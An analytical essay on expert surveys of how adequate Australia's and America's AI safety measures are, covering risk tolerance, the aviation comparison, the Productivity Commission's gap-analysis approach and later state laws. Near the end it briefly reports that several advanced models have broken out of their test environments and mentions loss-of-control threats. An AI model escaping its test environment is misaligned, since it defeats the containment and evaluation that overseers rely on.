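The best support for the ratings comes from facts that anyone can check, because a survey can't establish its own accuracy. In August 2025, Australia had no AI safety institute and no rule requiring developers to test their models for dangerous knowledge. A reader who considers both essential can conclude that the measures were inadequate without trusting the panel. It is much harder to check whether the police and the cybersecurity agency would have worked well together in a crisis.

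### How much risk is acceptable

Calling measures "inadequate" is partly a value judgement, because it implies that the remaining risk is higher than it should be. A cybersecurity specialist knows more than a town's residents about the chance of an attack on their water plant, but has no special authority on how much of that risk the residents should accept in exchange for cheaper water.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents to estimate the chance that AI would kill more than 10 million people before 2050 and, separately, to give the highest risk of catastrophe they thought worth running for the economic and strategic gains of AI leadership. Thirty-five percent set this limit below 1 percent, 12 percent set it at 20 percent or higher, and 24 percent were too uncertain to name one. People with similar careers therefore differed at least twentyfold in the risk they would tolerate.

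Of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, about 34 (61 percent) put the risk at or above their own limit. About 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit, and nine chose the same range for both. Someone who chose the range from 1 to 5 percent twice might have been thinking of a 2 percent risk and a 4 percent limit, which would put the risk within their limit. The heading of an appendix chart, which states that most experts place the risk *above* their own limit, is therefore wrong, because only 45 percent of these 56 people, or 23 percent of the whole panel, chose a higher range for the risk.

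It is still striking that so many experienced officials think the danger exceeds what they would accept, but they may agree on little else. This group would include a respondent who sees a 2 percent risk and would accept less than 1 percent, as well as one who sees a 50 percent risk and would accept 20. The researchers also didn't ask whether the government could reduce the risk to a level they would accept.

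### The comparison with aviation

Another way to set a limit is to borrow one from a technology people already accept. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey in which 94 percent of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Airline crashes kill about 150 people a year. Noetel, who also worked on the Delphi study, says expert forecasts imply that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than aviation, equivalent to five Boeing Dreamliners crashing every day. AI specialists' forecasts imply that it is 30,000 times riskier.

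The article doesn't show its calculation, but the median forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament give results close to both figures. The table assumes that the world population is 8 billion and that a catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly a tenth of humanity.

| | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2% | 12% |
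| Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.4% | 3% |
| Expected deaths by 2100 | 45 million | 312 million |
| Expected deaths per year, over 75 years | 600,000 | 4.2 million |
| Multiple of 150 aviation deaths | 4,000 | 28,000 |

Six hundred thousand deaths a year is also about five Dreamliners a day, with roughly 330 people on each.

The arithmetic is correct, but the image of daily crashes is misleading. Airline deaths happen every year, whereas the AI deaths are an average over possible futures, and the superforecasters estimate that no such catastrophe occurs in 98 percent of them. Noetel describes this as the risk Australians "currently face", but the forecasts cover the period to 2100, and the risk this year could be much lower.

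The factor also depends heavily on the chance of extinction, which is the hardest figure to check. If that chance were 0.04 percent instead of 0.4 percent, the factor would fall from 4,000 to about 1,700. The choice of unit matters too. At Noetel's figure of one death per 30 million flights, someone who flies twice a year has a 1 in 15 million chance of dying in a crash that year. On the superforecasters' figures, the average person's yearly risk from AI would be about 1 in 13,000, roughly 1,100 times as high.

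AI would fail any of these versions of the comparison. Even if the superforecasters overestimated the danger a hundredfold, the risk would still be 40 times the aviation figure. Some sceptics think the forecasts are thousands of times too high, and the comparison gives them no reason to change their minds because it is based on those forecasts.

The public's demand for aviation-level safety is weak evidence of what people would give up for it, since survey respondents can ask for safety without giving anything up. Noetel's questions about trade-offs are more informative. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. Half would refuse even a 1 percent risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. These answers support the premise well that the shortfall matters enough to act on, at least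 by the public's own values. But the question about delay assumed that it was certain to work, and Australia can't delay AI development in California.

### Whether action would help, and at what cost

The Delphi study of 24 risks most directly supports the view that action would reduce the danger. Its experts expected pragmatic measures to cut the chance that dangerous capabilities cause a catastrophe from 21.5 to 12 percent. However, the researchers described those measures as "cost-effective" in the question, so the experts took an acceptable cost for granted, and their answers can't show that the cost would be acceptable.

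In the American survey, 74 percent of respondents rated model testing 4 or 5 out of 5 for effectiveness, but they didn't estimate its cost. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) also reports experts' views on how effective various safeguards are. Three of its six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, which also supported the American survey. Such studies can help a government choose what to try, but it still needs evidence of how the safeguards perform.

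A government also needs to know how much a law would cost and how much it would reduce risk, and an adequacy rating provides neither. As an invented example, suppose a testing law would cost Australia A$1.2 billion over ten years. That is about 1 percent of the A$116 billion in extra output that AI could bring over a decade, according to the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). If the law's only benefit were to help prevent a disaster costing A$20 billion, it would have to reduce the chance of that disaster by six percentage points to pay for itself. For a disaster ten times as costly, 0.6 percentage points would be enough.

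### The case for finding the gaps first

The strongest organised opposition to new AI rules in Australia came from the Productivity Commission. In August 2025, Information Age reported that the Commission wanted the government to pause its work on mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. The Commission's final report, in December, recommended AI-specific regulation only as a last resort, for harms that neither existing law nor new technology-neutral law could deal with.

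The Productivity Commission argues that few of AI's harms are wholly new, and that the law should target the harm whatever tool someone uses to cause it. Its example is a 2024 Australian law that made it a crime to share sexual images of people without their consent. The law covers both real and fake images, so it still applies when the software changes.

The Commission therefore wants each agency to carry out a gap analysis before the government considers broad AI rules. Each agency would work out how much AI adds to a risk, who can control that risk, and whether existing law covers it, or could with amendments or better enforcement. The Therapeutic Goods Administration has already done this for medical products. It found its legislation largely appropriate but thought that terms such as "manufacturer" might need amending.

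The Commission objected that the proposed guardrails did not account for what existing regulation already did, might have classed common tools such as ChatGPT as high risk, and regulated companies' processes instead of the harm itself.

The Australian survey's ratings don't meet the Commission's criteria for a gap analysis, although Australians for AI Safety presented them as one. The survey found that 93 percent of experts consider measures against loss of control inadequate, but that finding doesn't identify a definition to amend or a power to add.

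The Commission wants the missing gap analyses to begin immediately, and many of its critics support them, but they disagree about what should happen in the meantime. The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* argues that delaying safeguards could expose people to significant harm. The Human Technology Institute told the Commission that the government could review existing law and develop the guardrails in parallel. The Commission replied that if guardrails were designed without the reviews, it would be unclear how they fitted with other rules.

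A more serious problem is that the Commission would give each review to the agency with expertise in that use of AI, but no agency is responsible for general-purpose AI, as the article in The Strategist points out. Every regulator could report that its field was well covered while Australia still had no rule about a model that can write malware to attack a water plant. The Commission expects the new AI Safety Institute to work with regulators, which would help if the institute has enough staff to look for risks that no regulator covers.

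The Commission also accepts that technology-neutral law sometimes isn't enough. It gives the example of cars, which must meet specific design rules before anyone can import them. Noetel makes a similar point about aviation, nuclear power and medicines. So the disagreement is partly about whether a powerful general-purpose model is more like a car, whose design needs its own rules, or a computer, whose misuse ordinary law can punish.

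### The cost of acting too early or too late

The Commission cites the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, as evidence that badly designed rules are expensive. In studies it cites, European firms cut data storage by 26 percent relative to American firms, and technology venture investment fell by 24 percent. Another study found that the law halved the number of new apps entering the market. The Commission acknowledges that most of this evidence is short-term and that some of the effects may have other causes.

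These findings are a good reason to be careful with rules that cover every high-risk use of AI. They are much less relevant to a law for the developers of the most capable models, which would apply to a few businesses rather than the huge number covered by the GDPR. The figures also measure only the GDPR's economic costs, not the value of the privacy it protects.

Businesses told the Commission that uncertainty about future rules was itself discouraging investment. But relying on old laws doesn't necessarily remove the uncertainty. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, note that Australian courts have heard almost no test cases on AI in areas such as negligence and consumer law. When an AI agent causes harm, neither the company nor the person harmed can be sure who is liable.

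Regulation might even help adoption. In Noetel's survey, 32 percent of people cited distrust of AI companies as a barrier to using AI, and about nine in ten said that safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust. Greater trust might not lead them to use AI more, however.

Bello y Villarino and Fraser also describe a dilemma formulated by the technology scholar David Collingridge. While a technology is new, a government can easily change the rules for it but can't yet foresee which rules it needs. By the time the need is obvious, change is slow and expensive. How a government should respond depends on which mistake it can undo. If a reporting rule proves burdensome, Parliament can repeal it, but nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model once it is released. The case for acting early is therefore much stronger for irreversible harms than for mistakes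 by a customer service chatbot.

### The case for speed

Experts who find serious gaps in a government's defences don't necessarily want it to slow AI down. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked whether AI development should favour speed or safety, the most common answer was "balanced", at 38 percent, and the rest divided almost evenly between the two. Safety led by only about three people, though in the report's foreword Shanahan and Reiner describe the result as a tilt towards caution.

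Respondents who wanted faster progress often saw caution as a danger. One complained of "a culture that confuses caution with control". Another wrote that the military that learned fastest would win even if its AI were slightly worse. Others argued that the armed forces can't learn to use AI without accepting some failures. The argument for moving faster is particularly strong in cyber defence, which 78 percent of respondents named among the areas of national security that could benefit most from AI. If criminals use AI to find flaws in a water utility's software, a utility without AI may not be able to fix them in time.

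The reply is that a government can speed up some uses of AI while restricting others. It could help utilities install defensive software and also require developers to test their most capable models before release. Respondents made a similar distinction in choosing which systems to prioritise. Only 10 percent chose highly autonomous, general-purpose AI, while 28 percent chose highly autonomous systems with a narrow purpose. But testing takes time, and a rival that skips it may get ahead. People who think losing this competition would be worse than a serious AI accident can accept every adequacy rating in the surveys and still oppose the delay.

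### Australia after the survey

Australia shows how a government can respond to such warnings without adopting the policy campaigners want. In September 2024, the government proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Two months later, a Senate committee recommended legislation for high-risk uses, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union. The expert survey came out in August 2025, during the argument over the Productivity Commission's proposed pause. In late November, the government announced an AI Safety Institute, and on 2 December it released a National AI Plan that relied on existing law and dropped the guardrails.

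There is no evidence that the survey caused any of these decisions. The institute filled a gap that critics had pointed out, but many other countries already had similar institutes. The government also didn't act on the survey organisers' call for an AI Act. The experts' ratings don't support one remedy over another, so a minister could agree that current measures were inadequate and still conclude that Australia needed better testing and enforcement instead of a new act.

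Some academics defended the plan. In Scimex's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* (2025), Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor, welcomed an approach based on finding gaps in the law, which she thought would help avoid both gaps and overlaps. Javaan Chahl, an engineering professor, argued that a legal definition of AI would almost inevitably cover ordinary software. That is a problem for a broad AI act, but less of one for a law that applies only to large developers of advanced models.

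Other academics quoted by Scimex were less convinced. Joseph Davis thought the plan was weakest on AI's risks. Timothy Koskie noted that existing laws had failed to protect the news media from digital platforms and doubted they would work better for AI. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called relying on older legislation a "structural gamble" because it could lead to regulatory upheaval later.

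Progress after the plan was slow at first. In March 2026 the institute was still recruiting staff, according to Bello y Villarino and Fraser. The government responded to the Senate inquiry in April, about 17 months after the committee reported. Jay, who directs an AI safety group in Sydney, complained in a letter, *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, that the government did not address the misuse of highly capable models or loss of control. The expert panel had found measures inadequate for these threats, among others. The inquiry was about *adopting* AI, which may partly explain the omission. Jay welcomed the institute but thought its budget was too small for the risks.

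By the time Tsipursky wrote *AI near misses*, the government had also announced stronger standards and closer cooperation among regulators. Tsipursky argues that Australia still needs a system for reporting AI incidents and near misses, like the one it has in aviation. Without one, if an AI agent nearly changed the chlorine dose in one town's water, the cybersecurity agency might not find out until another agent succeeded in the next town.

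### How the ratings age

A rating of a government's measures can go out of date because the measures improve or because the threat grows. Both have happened since August 2025. Australia now has an institute that tests AI, and several advanced models have broken out of their test environments. If 93 percent of a new panel again rated measures against loss of control inadequate, that wouldn't mean the government had done nothing since.

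Even answers within one survey can refer to different situations. In June 2026, while the American survey was open, the president issued a memorandum directing the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI models faster. Someone who named slow response as a gap in May was judging a slightly different policy from someone who did so in July.

Several US states have passed laws that address gaps the experts named. The details of the California and New York laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the details of the Illinois audits come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

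| Measure | Status | Gap it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Legal duties: published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days | Attacks that spread in minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Slow warning: incident reports within 72 hours | Who acts on a report |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Independent checks: yearly audits of large developers | The government's own ability to test models |
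| Britain's "Manchester Compact" | Proposed in November 2026 | International coordination on oversight, incidents and independent checks | Agreement by other countries |

California's law was already in force when the American panel answered, so the 48 percent who named legal frameworks as a gap evidently didn't think it was enough. They were mostly judging the federal government, and a state law doesn't give a federal agency more technical staff or the power to withdraw a model. The state laws may help Australians indirectly, since many of the models they use come from American companies, but a developer that reports an incident to New York officials may not have told the Australian government.

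The British proposal is at a much earlier stage. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office said Britain would pursue the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. Business Quarter (December 2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. For now, the proposal gives British officials no new power over a developer whose model is helping someone attack a water plant.
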